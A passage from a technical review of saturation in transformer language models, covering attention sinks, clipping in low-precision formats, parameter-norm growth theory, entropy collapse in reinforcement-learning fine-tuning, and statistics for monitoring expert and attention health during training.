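| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Dynamic Tanh in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
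| Attention gates that depend on the current token's vector | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Attention gates with fixed values | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Loss counted only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The largest activations shrank with extra normalisation or Dynamic Tanh, but the attention sinks remained. When the loss excluded early positions, most of the sinks disappeared and the largest activation grew tenfold.

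Researchers disagree about whether attention sinks are useful or a by-product that developers should remove. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks are useful because they limit how much information mixes between tokens. Every attention block mixes some, and after many blocks the tokens' vectors can become hard to distinguish. In the head they examined most closely, the first token had the smallest value vector, so attending to it added almost nothing to the other tokens' vectors. When they changed a single word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors if they had removed the special token that opens each text. About 80% of the heads in LLaMA 3.1 405B formed strong sinks.

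The Gemma experiment shows that a trained model relies on its sink, but the gated models in the table are evidence that developers can train a good model without one. On that evidence, Sun, Canziani and colleagues call sinks a learned workaround for a missing gate. Their results also fit poorly with the 2025 argument's prediction that models trained on longer contexts have stronger sinks. In their runs, 42% to 46% of heads had sinks whether the longest context was 256 tokens or 4,096, as long as training included short contexts.

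Removing attention sinks may improve performance on long contexts. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reviews experiments by Qiu and colleagues in which gating reduced the average largest activation from about 1,053 to about 94. At 128,000 tokens, beyond the length used in training, the gated model scored 58.8 on a long-context benchmark, compared with 31.7 for the ungated model. However, according to the review, deployed models now differ from the one tested in both architecture and context length.

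Developers can't easily add gates to a finished model. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists the need to train from scratch as a limitation of gating. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports better results after fine-tuning with its own method, which targets massive activations, than with gates inside the attention blocks. That comparison is weakened because the gates were added to models already trained without them.

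Heads without gates need another way to do nothing, so an attention sink in a standard softmax model is not a sign of a fault, even when it is saturated.

### Clipping at the limit of a number format

Computers store each activation in a format that has a largest possible value. Clipping replaces anything beyond that limit with the limit itself, and engineers call this saturation too. For example, an 8-bit format might cover the whole numbers from −127 to 127. If each step stands for 0.01, every activation above 1.27 becomes 1.27.

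A value clipped to the limit of its number format stops changing with its input, so its slope is exactly zero. The storage format causes this, not the function the network computes. Repeating the calculation in a format with a wide enough range removes the clipping, whereas a saturated tanh unit stays saturated in any format.

Massive activations make clipping more likely. The largest number in FP16, a common 16-bit format, is 65,504, and the peak activation in Gemma3-27B-it is more than ten times that. Standard FP16 arithmetic turns such a value into infinity unless the software clips it first. Clipping also changes how later layers respond. If the coordinate of 10,000 in the earlier example is cut to 500, normalisation divides by about 8, and the ordinary coordinates come out at 0.13, about twenty times larger than before. The block's response is less flat, but its input differs from what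 it received in training.

With only 8 bits, it is hard to avoid both clipping and coarse rounding. To fit 10,000 into 127 steps, each step must be about 79, so every coordinate of size 1 rounds to 0. With steps of 0.01, the ordinary coordinates are preserved, but the 10,000 is clipped to 1.27.

Chen, Tian and colleagues compared setting the scale by the largest value with clipping at the 99.9th percentile. They tested eight models, each at the layer with the highest peak, and measured the ratio of signal power to error power in decibels, where 10 dB means the error has a tenth of the signal's power. Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has one of the lowest peaks, scored 29.1 dB without clipping and 26.3 dB with it. Most models with medium or high peaks scored 10 to 14 dB without clipping and only 0.2 to 0.4 dB with it, which means the error was almost as powerful as the signal. Two other Qwen3.5 models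 also had fairly low peaks but scored well below the 0.8B model, so the peak isn't the only factor.

A few huge values dominate this score, which does not measure how well the model still works. In the example with one coordinate at 10,000, rounding to steps of 79 sets all 4,095 ordinary coordinates to zero, but the result still scores about 44 dB. Clipping scored very low because the clipped values held nearly all of the signal's power.

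### Plateaus in loss and benchmark scores

Researchers also use "saturation" to mean that a model's loss has stopped falling. Saturated units can cause this, as the stalled top layer did in the 2010 experiments. But the loss also levels off when the model is too small for the data or when only the unpredictable part of the text is left.

In *Gradient dissent in language model training and saturation*, Mircea, Lobacheva and Rish studied small language models whose learning stalls abruptly. They split the gradient at the output layer into a part that raises the score of the correct token and a part that lowers the scores of the others. As the models stalled, both parts grew very large but pointed in opposite directions, so they largely cancelled. For example, parts of 1,000 and −999 add up to 1. In a saturated unit, by contrast, the activation function is nearly flat, and its small slope shrinks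 the gradient passing through it. Measuring the slopes and the separate parts of the gradient would distinguish the two causes. The researchers leave open whether the stall comes from limited capacity or from the way training proceeds.

Attention can also become more concentrated while the loss is still falling. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues doubled their 7-billion-parameter model's training to 200 billion tokens, perplexity fell from 10.1 to 9.5 and the share of attention heads with a sink rose from 46.0% to 63.3%. Not every sink is saturated, but a falling loss doesn't rule out growing saturation in the attention blocks.

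A benchmark is saturated when scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish between models. Suppose one model fails on one question in 100 and another on one in 1,000. On a test of 100 questions, the first has a 37% chance of a perfect score and the second a 90% chance, so both may well score 100 despite a tenfold difference in error rate. Their scores give no information about activation slopes inside either model. A longer or harder test can separate the models again without changing their weights.

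## How saturation changes over a training run

Weight growth alone could saturate a network during training by pushing sums and scores onto the flat parts of the curves. Merrill and colleagues formalized this idea as a theorem in 2020 and tested it on the language models of the time.

### The saturated network as a limit

Let f(x; θ) be a network's output for an input x and parameters θ. Merrill and colleagues multiply all the parameters by a constant c and define the saturated network as the limit when c grows without bound:

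sf(x; θ) = lim (c → ∞) f(x; cθ).

*Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (Merrill, 2021) describes saturation in a single logistic unit with weights w. As w is scaled up toward infinity, the unit's output approaches 1 if wx is positive and 0 if it is negative, so the smooth curve becomes a step. In the same way, each attention softmax puts all its weight on the highest logit, or divides it evenly if several tie for highest.

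The theorem assumes that the parameters approach c(t) × θ′ as training time t increases, where c(t) is a number that grows to infinity and θ′ is a fixed vector with no zero entries. On every input, the network's output then converges to that of a saturated network. The proof is little more than a substitution, so the result depends mainly on the assumption of uniform growth. Every parameter must grow at the same rate up to a constant, so the parameter vector gets longer while its direction settles.

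A network's parameter norm can rise without all its weights growing equally. If the feed-forward weights double while the query and key weights stay the same, the norm rises, but the attention softmaxes may be no closer to saturation. The theorem also describes training that never ends and doesn't give a rate, so only measurements can show how close a real run gets to saturation.

### Norm growth in T5

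Merrill and colleagues measured the parameter norm in 104 checkpoints of T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters. The norm grew in proportion to √t, with an almost perfect fit. It grew faster in later layers than in earlier ones, but still in proportion to √t. The norm also grew in all the 38-million-parameter models they trained themselves.

The parameter norm grows in proportion to √t if the training steps are equal in length and each is at right angles to the current parameters, because each step then adds its squared length to the squared norm, by Pythagoras' theorem. In T5, the cosine between the step and the parameters rose to about 0.15 early on and then fell towards 0, which is consistent with this explanation. If the steps had pointed in the same direction as the parameters, the norm would have grown much faster under the researchers' model, up to e^(√t).

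The growth of the parameter norm depends on the learning rate, which sets the length of each step. T5's learning rate fell as 1/√t, slowly enough for the norm to keep rising. Merrill notes in the 2021 survey that the norm converges if the steps shrink exponentially. For example, if each step is 1% shorter than the last and the parameters start near zero, the norm never exceeds about seven times the length of the first step.

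The evidence that the direction of T5's parameter vector settled is weaker than the evidence that its norm grew. The cosine between consecutive checkpoints approached 1, which Merrill and colleagues took to suggest that the direction was converging. But consecutive positions also become almost parallel in a high-dimensional random walk, whose distance from the start also grows as √t. The walk's direction still changes substantially over longer intervals, and its position after 400,000 steps has a cosine of only about 0.5 with its position after 100,000.

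To test for saturation, the researchers multiplied the parameters of finished models by 1,000 and compared the internal vectors with the originals on 100 English sentences. A cosine similarity of 1 means that a vector's direction did not change. In the final layer, the similarity was at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet but 0.65 for RoBERTa, whose second-to-last layer reached 0.94. BERT scored lower, perhaps because its pretraining was shorter than RoBERTa's. Every trained model scored higher than a random network of the same design. The random networks scored about 0 except for T5's, so training may not account for all of T5's similarity.

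The 38-million-parameter models all reached 1.00. Merrill and colleagues could not say why these saturated more fully than the larger ones, but suggested model size, starting weights, optimiser and training objective as possible reasons.

Cosine similarity to the saturated network measures saturation only indirectly. A ReLU network without biases would score 1.00 even with random weights, because multiplying its weights by 1,000 rescales the output without changing its direction. A high score means that pushing every softmax to its limit would hardly change the direction of the model's vectors, but it doesn't show how many heads have a slope near zero on ordinary text.

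### What a saturated transformer can compute

Replacing a network's smooth activation functions with step functions makes it resemble a logic circuit, and theorists can then prove what it can compute. They usually ask which formal languages, or sets of strings, it can recognise. To recognise a language, the network must accept every string in the set and reject all others.

A transformer whose attention heads each select exactly one position can recognise only languages in the class AC⁰. Circuits of AND and OR gates can decide these languages with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows polynomially with the length of the string. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* proves that saturated heads, which can also average over tied positions, are more powerful. For example, the language of strings with more 1s than 0s is outside AC⁰, but a saturated head can average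 over all the positions, and a later layer can check whether the result is above one half.

The same paper proves that saturated transformers using floating-point numbers recognise only languages in TC⁰, a class that also allows threshold gates, which check whether at least k of their inputs are 1. *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* (2023) extends this limit to uniform circuits, for which a single procedure constructs the circuit for every string length. The limit depends on the number format, because with unlimited precision the same kind of network could recognise any language. In floating point, each token's vector holds a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the string's length. That is enough to count but not to store the whole string, so a representation of nested structure has to be spread over many tokens.

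There is some evidence that these idealised networks predict what real ones learn. According to Merrill's survey, saturated simple recurrent networks have only finite memory, and trained ones can't reliably recognise a run of a's followed by an equal number of b's. Saturated long short-term memory networks can count, and trained ones learn to recognise these strings, but both the saturated and trained versions fail on nested brackets of several types. Saturated transformers can solve the same counting task with two attention heads, and trained transformers learn simple counting tasks in a similar way.

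On this account, saturation makes a network easier to describe in principle, because step functions allow fewer possible behaviours than smooth curves. But the theorems cover whole classes of networks, so they show the limits of what a nearly saturated model can compute in one pass over a text, not which of the possible functions it has learned.

### Growth in the attention logits

An attention logit is the dot product of a query and a key, so growth in the query weights multiplies growth in the key weights. If both matrices double, every logit quadruples, and so does every gap between logits. If both follow T5's √t trend, the gaps grow in proportion to t. Take a head that chooses between two tokens and has a gap of 1 at step 10,000:

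| Training step | Relative size of query and key weights | Gap between logits | Softmax derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 40,000 | 2 | 4 | 0.018 |
| 90,000 | 3 | 9 | 0.00012 |

The weights triple, and the derivative falls by a factor of about 1,600.

The effect is even stronger in the simplified transformer that Merrill and colleagues analyse. The vectors that enter its attention block also grow with the parameters, and each logit contains them twice, once through the query and once through the key, so doubling every parameter multiplies the logits by 16.

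In current models, normalisation fixes the size of each vector before it enters the attention block, so doubling both the query and key matrices multiplies the logits by 4, provided that the normalisation layer's learned multipliers don't grow too. Normalisation also cancels much of the growth elsewhere. If everything that feeds the residual stream doubles, the next normalisation layer cancels the doubling. But it doesn't limit the growth of the query and key matrices. Some newer designs normalise the queries and keys as well, so the logits no longer grow with those matrices.

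Weight decay counteracts growth more directly, by shrinking every weight by a small fraction at each step. The norm stops rising when this shrinkage cancels the length that each new step adds. Merrill and colleagues tested a range of settings by training small models for one pass over Wikitext-2, a corpus of Wikipedia text. Strong decay prevented growth, but they concluded that growth was probable at 0.01, the default in the software they used. (Their appendix also places the threshold between 0.001 and 0.01, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.)

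The test was too short to show what happens in a long run. With the default learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 0.01 removes 0.001% of each weight per step, so it needs on the order of 100,000 steps to take full effect. One pass over a corpus of about two million words takes a few thousand steps at most.

### A larger run in which the norm fell

Merrill (2024), in *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*, repeated the measurement on a later and larger run, that of OLMo 7B 0724, an open 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. Unlike in T5, the parameter norm, excluding embeddings, decreased consistently during pretraining. Merrill lists weight decay, the learning rate schedule, the optimiser and model size as possible reasons for the difference, but did not test which was responsible.

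While the typical parameter shrank, a few of the largest moved steadily away from the median. A broader measure of how unevenly parameter sizes were spread fell at first and began to rise after 40,000 steps. Activations on 500 documents also tended to shrink overall, except in the final layer, where their size levelled off, while outliers emerged in the early layers. The embedding layer ended with ten activations beyond the range seen at the start of training. After layer 12, each layer had at most one and usually none.

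OLMo therefore violates the theorem's assumption in two ways, since its parameters neither grew overall nor kept their proportions. Its attention heads may still be saturated, because Merrill did not measure logits or slopes, and the query and key weights in some heads could have grown while the total fell. But the argument from uniform growth to saturation does not apply to OLMo, and the direct evidence for uniform growth comes from T5-base and models of 38 million parameters.

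Merrill was concerned that small activations could make OLMo's training unstable. If a vector's root mean square is 0.01, normalisation can multiply gradients by 100, whereas a massive activation weakens them.

### Slow climbs and early peaks

The Pythia models provide a more detailed record of how outliers develop. Their developers released 154 checkpoints for each model, spread over 143,000 training steps. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues tracked the ratio of the largest activation to the median in each layer of nine of these models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

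Two patterns appeared. In the middle layers, the ratio climbed quickly at first and then ever more slowly, and was still rising when training ended. In the first few and last few layers, it typically peaked within 60,000 steps and then declined without any intervention. Both patterns fit one formula,

f(t) = A × e^(−λx) × log(x) + K, where x = γt + t₀.

The parameter A sets the height of the curve, λ the rate of decay, γ and t₀ the timing, and K the baseline. When λ is 0, the curve is a logarithm and never peaks, but with a larger λ it peaks and then declines.

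The fit was very close, with a mean R² of 0.984 over 188 layers, but a close fit was easier to achieve because each layer had its own five parameters and most of the curves were smooth. From a model's architecture alone, the researchers could predict the final level well, but the timing and height of the rise only moderately well. They averaged over just ten text sequences, although the ratios varied little between them.

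A logarithm has no upper limit, but each doubling of training adds only about the same amount. The Ling-mini checkpoints roughly fit this pattern, with rises of 1,376 and 1,216 over two successive doublings of the training data. Both records therefore favour slow growth over a sudden rise late in training.

The ratio is relevant to saturation only because massive activations cause flattening in normalisation layers. This flattening probably increases slowly throughout training in the middle layers, but eases after the peak in the outer layers, though this too is only probable. Someone who examined only the final checkpoint would therefore underestimate how strong the flattening had been in the outer layers.

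### Sudden collapse in attention

Attention can also concentrate abruptly. *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2023) reports the entropy of the attention weights, averaged over heads, positions and examples, while transformers trained. When an image classifier's loss oscillated early in training, its attention entropy dipped sharply at the same moments. When the researchers doubled the learning rate, the entropy of every layer fell to nearly zero and training diverged.

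They also proved how low the entropy can go. Let T be the number of tokens, and let σ be the largest factor by which the product of the query and key matrices can stretch a vector, multiplied by a measure of the size of the inputs. With β = e^(−σ√(T/(T−1))), the entropy of a head's weights for one token is at least

log(1 + (T−1)β) + σ√(T(T−1)) β / (1 + (T−1)β).

Attention spread evenly over 1,000 tokens has an entropy of 6.91. The lowest possible entropy is 6.40 when σ is 5, 0.48 when it is 10, and 0.00004 when it is 20. σ doubles if the query and key matrices each grow by about 41%. Steady growth in the weights could therefore change attention suddenly, but the formula gives only a lower bound, and a real head's entropy may stay far above it.

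An experiment by Zhai and colleagues supports the view that concentrated attention can cause instability and doesn't merely accompany it. They multiplied all the attention logits of an image classifier by ten in the middle of training. When they did this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising, attention entropy dropped to nearly zero and training became unstable. When they did it at epoch 50, entropy fell less and then recovered, but the classifier ended up less accurate than one they had left alone. They attribute the difference to the curvature of the loss, which exceeded the limit for stable training only after the early intervention.

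Collapsed attention tended to come with large gradients, although saturation might be expected to make gradients vanish. This is probably because a saturated softmax is like a step function, flat almost everywhere but very steep at the edge. Multiplying the logits by ten makes the softmax less sensitive to the original scores where one token clearly leads, but up to ten times as sensitive where two tokens nearly tie. A few near ties could then dominate the gradient.

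Normalisation layers did not prevent the collapse. Most of the experiments used image, speech and translation models, some of them unusually deep or trained with deliberately unfavourable settings, and all date from 2023 or earlier. They show that rapid collapse is possible and sometimes reversible, but not how often it occurs in large language models trained with current methods.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

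After pretraining, developers often train the model further with reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a checker scores them, and training makes the tokens in above-average responses more likely and those in below-average responses less likely. A response's advantage is roughly how far its score is above the average.

This changes how saturation in the output softmax affects learning. In pretraining, the logarithm in the loss ensures that a confident mistake gets a strong correction. Reinforcement learning corrects only what the model actually writes. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, derive the gradient for each token's score. Leaving out a factor that starts at 1, it is (1 − p) × A for a token that the model wrote and −p × A for one that it did not, where p is the token's probability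 and A is the advantage. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities p and 1 − p and advantages A and B. Averaged over what the model writes, the gradient for the first token's score is

p × (1 − p) × A − (1 − p) × p × B = p(1 − p)(A − B).

The softmax slope p(1 − p) applies here too. If the model gives the worse token a probability of 0.99995, it samples the better one about once in 20,000 attempts, and the average correction is tiny.

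Training also tends to push probabilities towards that state. A model mostly writes tokens that are already likely, and those tokens become even likelier when they earn a positive advantage. Jin and colleagues confirmed this effect by training only on tokens with zero or positive advantage, which produced the lowest entropy of all their runs. Entropy stayed high when they trained only on tokens with zero or negative advantage.

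The usual measure is policy entropy, the average entropy of the next-token probabilities as the model writes. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that entropy consistently dropped sharply early in training when no countermeasures were used. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) reports that two standard training methods frequently produce the same early drop, followed by a continuing decline towards zero. Most of this change comes near the start of training, whereas massive activations grow slowly.

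Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks with 64 attempts per problem. The model's policy entropy was about 0.37 before training.

| Training | Policy entropy | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.37 | 20.4% | 68.4% |
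| One update per batch of responses | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Four updates, with a term that keeps entropy near its starting value | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Four updates, with a higher limit on increases in a token's probability | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |

If every token were a choice between two options, an entropy of 0.37 would correspond to probabilities of about 88% and 12%, and an entropy of 0.018 to about 99.7% and 0.3%. The softmax slope would fall from 0.11 to 0.0026. Real text mixes many near-certain tokens with a few open choices, so the average is a poor guide to any particular token. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites theoretical work finding that entropy collapse restricts the gradients available for further training, as the smaller slope would suggest.

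Researchers disagree about whether a model has to give up entropy to improve. Cui and colleagues fitted benchmark performance R to the equation R = −a × e^H + b, where H is the policy entropy and a and b are constants. By that equation, a run whose entropy falls from 0.37 to 0.018 has achieved about 96% of its possible gain. But the trained models in the table differ thirtyfold in entropy and by less than 1.5 points in average accuracy. The run that kept its entropy near the starting value improved as much as the one whose entropy collapsed. The equation may describe runs without countermeasures against entropy loss well, but not hold generally. Results from Cui and colleagues' own countermeasures also suggest that a model can improve while keeping more of its entropy. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for a training library, reports that one of them kept entropy more than ten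 times higher than in the standard run and raised the average score of a 32-billion-parameter model from 45.8 to 52.2.

Some loss of entropy may be unavoidable. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the highest possible entropy falls as the expected reward rises. If 10 of 1,000 possible responses are correct, for example, a model that always answers correctly can spread its probability over only those ten. But it could still choose evenly among them, so the theorem doesn't explain entropy falling to nearly zero on problems with many good answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that some researchers have improved performance by deliberately lowering entropy, and treats the causal link between entropy and performance as an open question.

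The collapse had other effects that don't show up in average accuracy. As entropy fell, the model's responses became less varied. The model also became more confident in both correct and incorrect responses, and the gap in confidence between them narrowed, so its probabilities were a poorer guide to whether it was right. Jin and colleagues found that rewarding low entropy made this worse and rewarding high entropy reduced it. The training problems were all mathematical, but entropy also fell to a lesser extent on prompts from other fields.

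Policy entropy can recover during a run. When training included a term to keep entropy near its starting value, entropy first fell sharply, then rose again and fluctuated around the target. It can also rise too far. *What Broke & Why*, a 2026 practical guide to this kind of training, follows a search agent through several runs. Entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps of the first run, but rose out of control in a later one.

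Most of this evidence comes from open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and from mathematics problems. Two exceptions are the search agent and *ENVS* (2026), which tested agents that operate a computer's graphical interface. On 54 screen states held out from training, the agent trained with reinforcement learning had lower entropy in its choice of actions than the model it started from, while an agent trained on the results of a branching search had higher entropy.

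## Measuring saturation while a model trains

Developers follow a training run mainly through its loss, the size of its gradients and the test scores of occasional checkpoints. All three can look normal while a component of the model is failing, so some developers also record statistics from inside the network.

### Runaway experts behind a steady loss

In February 2026, the developer StepFun described such a fault in *Step 3.5 Flash*, its report on a mixture-of-experts model with 196 billion parameters. In 42 of the model's 45 layers, a router picks 8 of 288 experts for each token, and an additional shared expert processes every token. The loss spiked only once while StepFun trained the model on 17.2 trillion tokens.

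As the experts specialised, the outputs of a few of them, often only one or two per layer, began to grow rapidly in the deepest layers, while the median expert's output stayed the same size. Layer 38 remained stable, but in layer 45, the last one, the gap between the largest and the median output widened quickly while the loss hardly changed.

StepFun tracked the growth with the ratio

R = maxᵢ ‖yᵢ‖ / medianᵢ ‖yᵢ‖,

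where ‖yᵢ‖ is the size of expert i's output. Suppose 287 experts have outputs of size 10 and one has an output of size 1,000. The ratio is then 100, but the average size is only 13.4, so an average would barely register the problem.

The cause was a shortcut. With so many small experts, one can learn to do nothing but predict the second token of a single frequent pair from the first. The model's final vector is the normalised sum of what all the layers add. As with a massive activation, one expert's output can grow so large that this vector saturates and barely responds to the other experts and the attention blocks. If the rest of the sum has length 10 and the expert adds a vector of length 1,000 at a right angle to it, the rest contributes a component only 1% as long as the whole vector.

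StepFun tested the explanation by feeding an affected expert the vector the router uses to identify that expert's tokens, then predicting the next token from the expert's output alone. The predicted probabilities matched the real data.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, sped up the growth. Normalisation weakens the gradients of very large values, which can slow the growth under Adam, a widely used optimiser. StepFun used Muon, which discards the size of the gradient, so it keeps enlarging the same few directions at full strength.

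*Step 3.5 Flash* compares weight clipping and activation clipping against a baseline with no clipping. Weight clipping rescales an expert's weight matrix whenever its largest output exceeds a limit. If the limit is 100 and the largest output is 400, every weight is divided by 4. Weight clipping only delayed the explosion. Activation clipping, which limits individual activations inside the expert before its last matrix, kept the largest outputs bounded in every layer. The difference makes sense because the huge outputs came from two sums lining up on a few dimensions, which did not require large weights.

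The loss curves of all three versions were indistinguishable. The comparison covers only loss and output sizes, so it doesn't show whether the unclipped model would also have behaved differently. Activation clipping also creates its own flat region, but StepFun considers the harm negligible because well-behaved activations rarely reach the limit.

### An arithmetic fault in the attention gradients

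Huang and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with deliberately damaged arithmetic in FlashAttention to find out how early traces of the fault appear. The model had 8 billion parameters, 1 billion of them used for each token. FlashAttention is a widely used program that computes attention in a fused kernel, which performs all the steps in fast on-chip memory and never stores the full table of logits.

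The experiment builds on known failures of FlashAttention in BF16, a 16-bit number format. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) traced them to biased rounding errors, which tend to go in one direction, combined with internal representations that are similar across tokens and training steps. Together, these cause the errors to push the weights the same way repeatedly. A small change to FlashAttention reduced the bias, which let the unwanted updates cancel.

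Neither condition is a form of saturation. Even a rounding error that occurred only at weights of exactly 1 would not imply saturation. FlashAttention subtracts the largest logit in each row before it applies the exponential, so every row's top weight is exactly 1 at that stage. If two tokens tie for the largest logit, both have a weight of 1 before normalisation and 0.5 afterwards, where the softmax is most sensitive.

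Huang and colleagues exaggerated the rounding by deleting binary digits from two quantities that FlashAttention uses to compute gradients. In the harshest setting, they deleted every binary digit after the first, so 1.9 became 1 and 3.9 became 2. This fault isn't saturation either, since it corrupts the gradients but leaves the slope of the softmax unchanged. The experiment is still relevant because it shows how long an internal fault can go unnoticed.

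Biased errors accumulate faster than random ones. Suppose each error consists of a constant bias of 0.01 and random noise of about 1. After 10,000 errors, the accumulated bias and noise are both about 100. After a million, the bias is 10,000 and the noise is only about 1,000. Because the bias points in a few fixed directions, it should gradually dominate the recent changes in the weights.

To detect this, the researchers took the difference between the attention weights and their values 500 steps earlier. They summarised it by its effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which the weights are changing:

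effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²,

where the singular values σᵢ measure how strong the change is in each direction. A change spread equally over 100 directions has an effective rank of 100, and a change in a single direction has an effective rank of 1. They also computed the stable rank, which compares the total strength with that of the strongest direction.

At step 15,000 of the harshest run, the stable rank of the weight changes was 51% of its value in a healthy run, and the effective rank was 87%. Loss and gradient size were still falling, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, was still improving. The loss did not start rising until around step 19,000. The ranks of the weights themselves were only slightly low at step 15,000, at 96% and 97% of the healthy values, because recent changes are small compared with the existing weights.

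The milder faults were easier to detect in the product of the query and key matrices, which determines the logits. In the middle setting, the loss rose around step 36,000. At step 35,000, the effective rank was 16.6% below the healthy run's when computed from the separate matrices and 25.8% below when computed from the first-order change in their product. In the mildest setting, the shortfalls were 3.5% and 9.9%, and the researchers marked no upturn in the loss.

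All these percentages depend on comparison with a healthy run. Huang and colleagues note that healthy updates can also have a low rank, so the warning sign is a departure from the healthy trajectory. The developer of a very large model usually trains it only once and would have to guess that trajectory from smaller runs.

### Router entropy under stress

The same paper also tracks router entropy during training, which measures saturation more directly than changes in the attention weights do.

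Huang and colleagues varied the learning rate from 0.00005 to 0.05. Without a loss term to balance the load between experts, higher learning rates made router entropy fall earlier and further and stay lower. With the balancing term, entropy recovered in several runs after an early fall, but it stayed low at the highest learning rate.

Their explanation starts from the gap between the leading expert's score and a competitor's. When the feedback from training favours the leader, larger steps widen the gap faster. Small batches also add noise to the gap. The variance of this noise is proportional to the squared learning rate divided by the batch size, so at the same learning rate, a batch of 24 sequences gives 16 times the variance of a batch of 384. Feedback from training can then widen a lead that began as noise.

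The results broadly agree. At a learning rate of 0.001, entropy recovered with batch sizes of 96 and 384 but stayed lower with 24. At 0.01, it recovered only with 384. The settings were deliberately varied in one small model, so the results show that the monitor responds to router saturation but not how often saturation occurs in practice.

Router entropy did not reveal the arithmetic fault in attention. At step 15,000 of the harshest run, the entropy was within 0.6% of its healthy value, while the effective rank of the change in the query-key product was about 13% too low. A developer therefore needs to monitor each component separately.

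Some developers instead measure the similarity between the router's weight vectors for different experts. This can mislead, because adding the same vector to every expert's weights makes them more alike without changing any routing decision. The average similarity is about 0 in GPT-OSS-120B and about 0.5 in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, yet both routers have about 94% of the maximum entropy.

### A practical set of monitors

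No single statistic covers every place where a language model can saturate. The statistics below cover the main ones, along with dead units and outliers. In the formulas, p is a probability or attention weight, s is a unit's summed input, f is its activation function and a is its output.

| Quantity | Formula | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Units with a near-zero slope | share of unit–input pairs where the absolute value of f′(s) is below ε | rising share |
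| Softmax sensitivity | 1 − Σⱼ pⱼ² | near 0 |
| Attention entropy | −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ, divided by log N for N visible tokens | near 0 |
| Router entropy | −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, divided by log n for n experts | near 0 |
| Largest attention logit | max over i, j of (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d, where d is the length of a query | continued growth |
| Dead units | share of units where the absolute value of a is below δ on every input | rising share |
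| Expert size ratios | max/median and min/median of output size | far above 1, or near 0 |
| Outlier ratio | largest absolute activation / root mean square | rapid growth |

The slope threshold ε should depend on the curve. For a logistic unit, 1% of the maximum slope is 0.0025, which the unit reaches at a sum of about 6. SiLU, the curve in SwiGLU, needs a different test because its slope passes through zero at a sum of about −1.3, where the curve turns without staying flat. A slope threshold would wrongly count sums near that point as saturated. Counting only gate sums below −7 avoids this error. The slope is about −0.005 at −7 and approaches zero as the sum becomes more negative.

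Softmax sensitivity is the sum of the derivatives of the attention weights, each with respect to its own logit. It is 0.49 for logits of 2, 1 and 0, and 0.00009 for logits of 20, 10 and 0. Attention spread evenly over 1,000 tokens gives 0.999, so the statistic distinguishes evenly spread attention from saturation.

Attention entropy has to be divided by log N because a token near the start of a text has few others to attend to, which limits its entropy. The maximum is 0.69 for a token that can attend to two tokens and 6.9 for one that can attend to 1,000. Entropy also detects concentration on any token, so it registers attention sinks that have moved away from the first position, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* points out.

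The largest logit is an indirect measure. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) proves that if one of N tokens has a weight of at least 1 − ε, here with ε as the weight left for all the others, the highest and lowest logits must differ by at least

log((N − 1)(1 − ε) / ε).

For one token among 1,000 to receive 99% of the attention weight, the largest and smallest logits must differ by at least 11.5. A larger gap doesn't prove that the weight is this concentrated, since two tokens may tie for the largest logit while a third lies far below. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) instead records the standard deviation of each head's logits, along with the entropy, in checkpoints of the Pythia and OLMo-2 models. Unlike the maximum, the standard deviation doesn't change when all the logits rise by the same amount.

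### Expert monitoring in Motif 3

Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) publishes numerical thresholds for its monitors, which few developers do. The model has 314 billion parameters, and in 51 of its 53 layers a router picks 8 of 384 experts for each token.

| Statistic | Usually healthy | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per expert, minimum/median | above 0.7 | below 0.3 |
| Size of experts' output weights, minimum/median | above 0.8 | sharp fall below 0.5 |
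| Output size of routed experts/shared expert | above about 0.3 | near 0 |
| Highest cosine similarity between two experts' average outputs | below 0.5 | above 0.8 |
| Largest activation/root mean square | not given | above about 10 |

The first statistic shows whether the router is sending an expert too few tokens. The output weights show a less visible fault, in which an expert keeps receiving tokens but contributes less and less. StepFun found the same fault and concluded that routing counts are not a sensitive sign of it. It recommends tracking the sizes of each expert's activations and weights and watching for a minimum that falls while the median stays stable.

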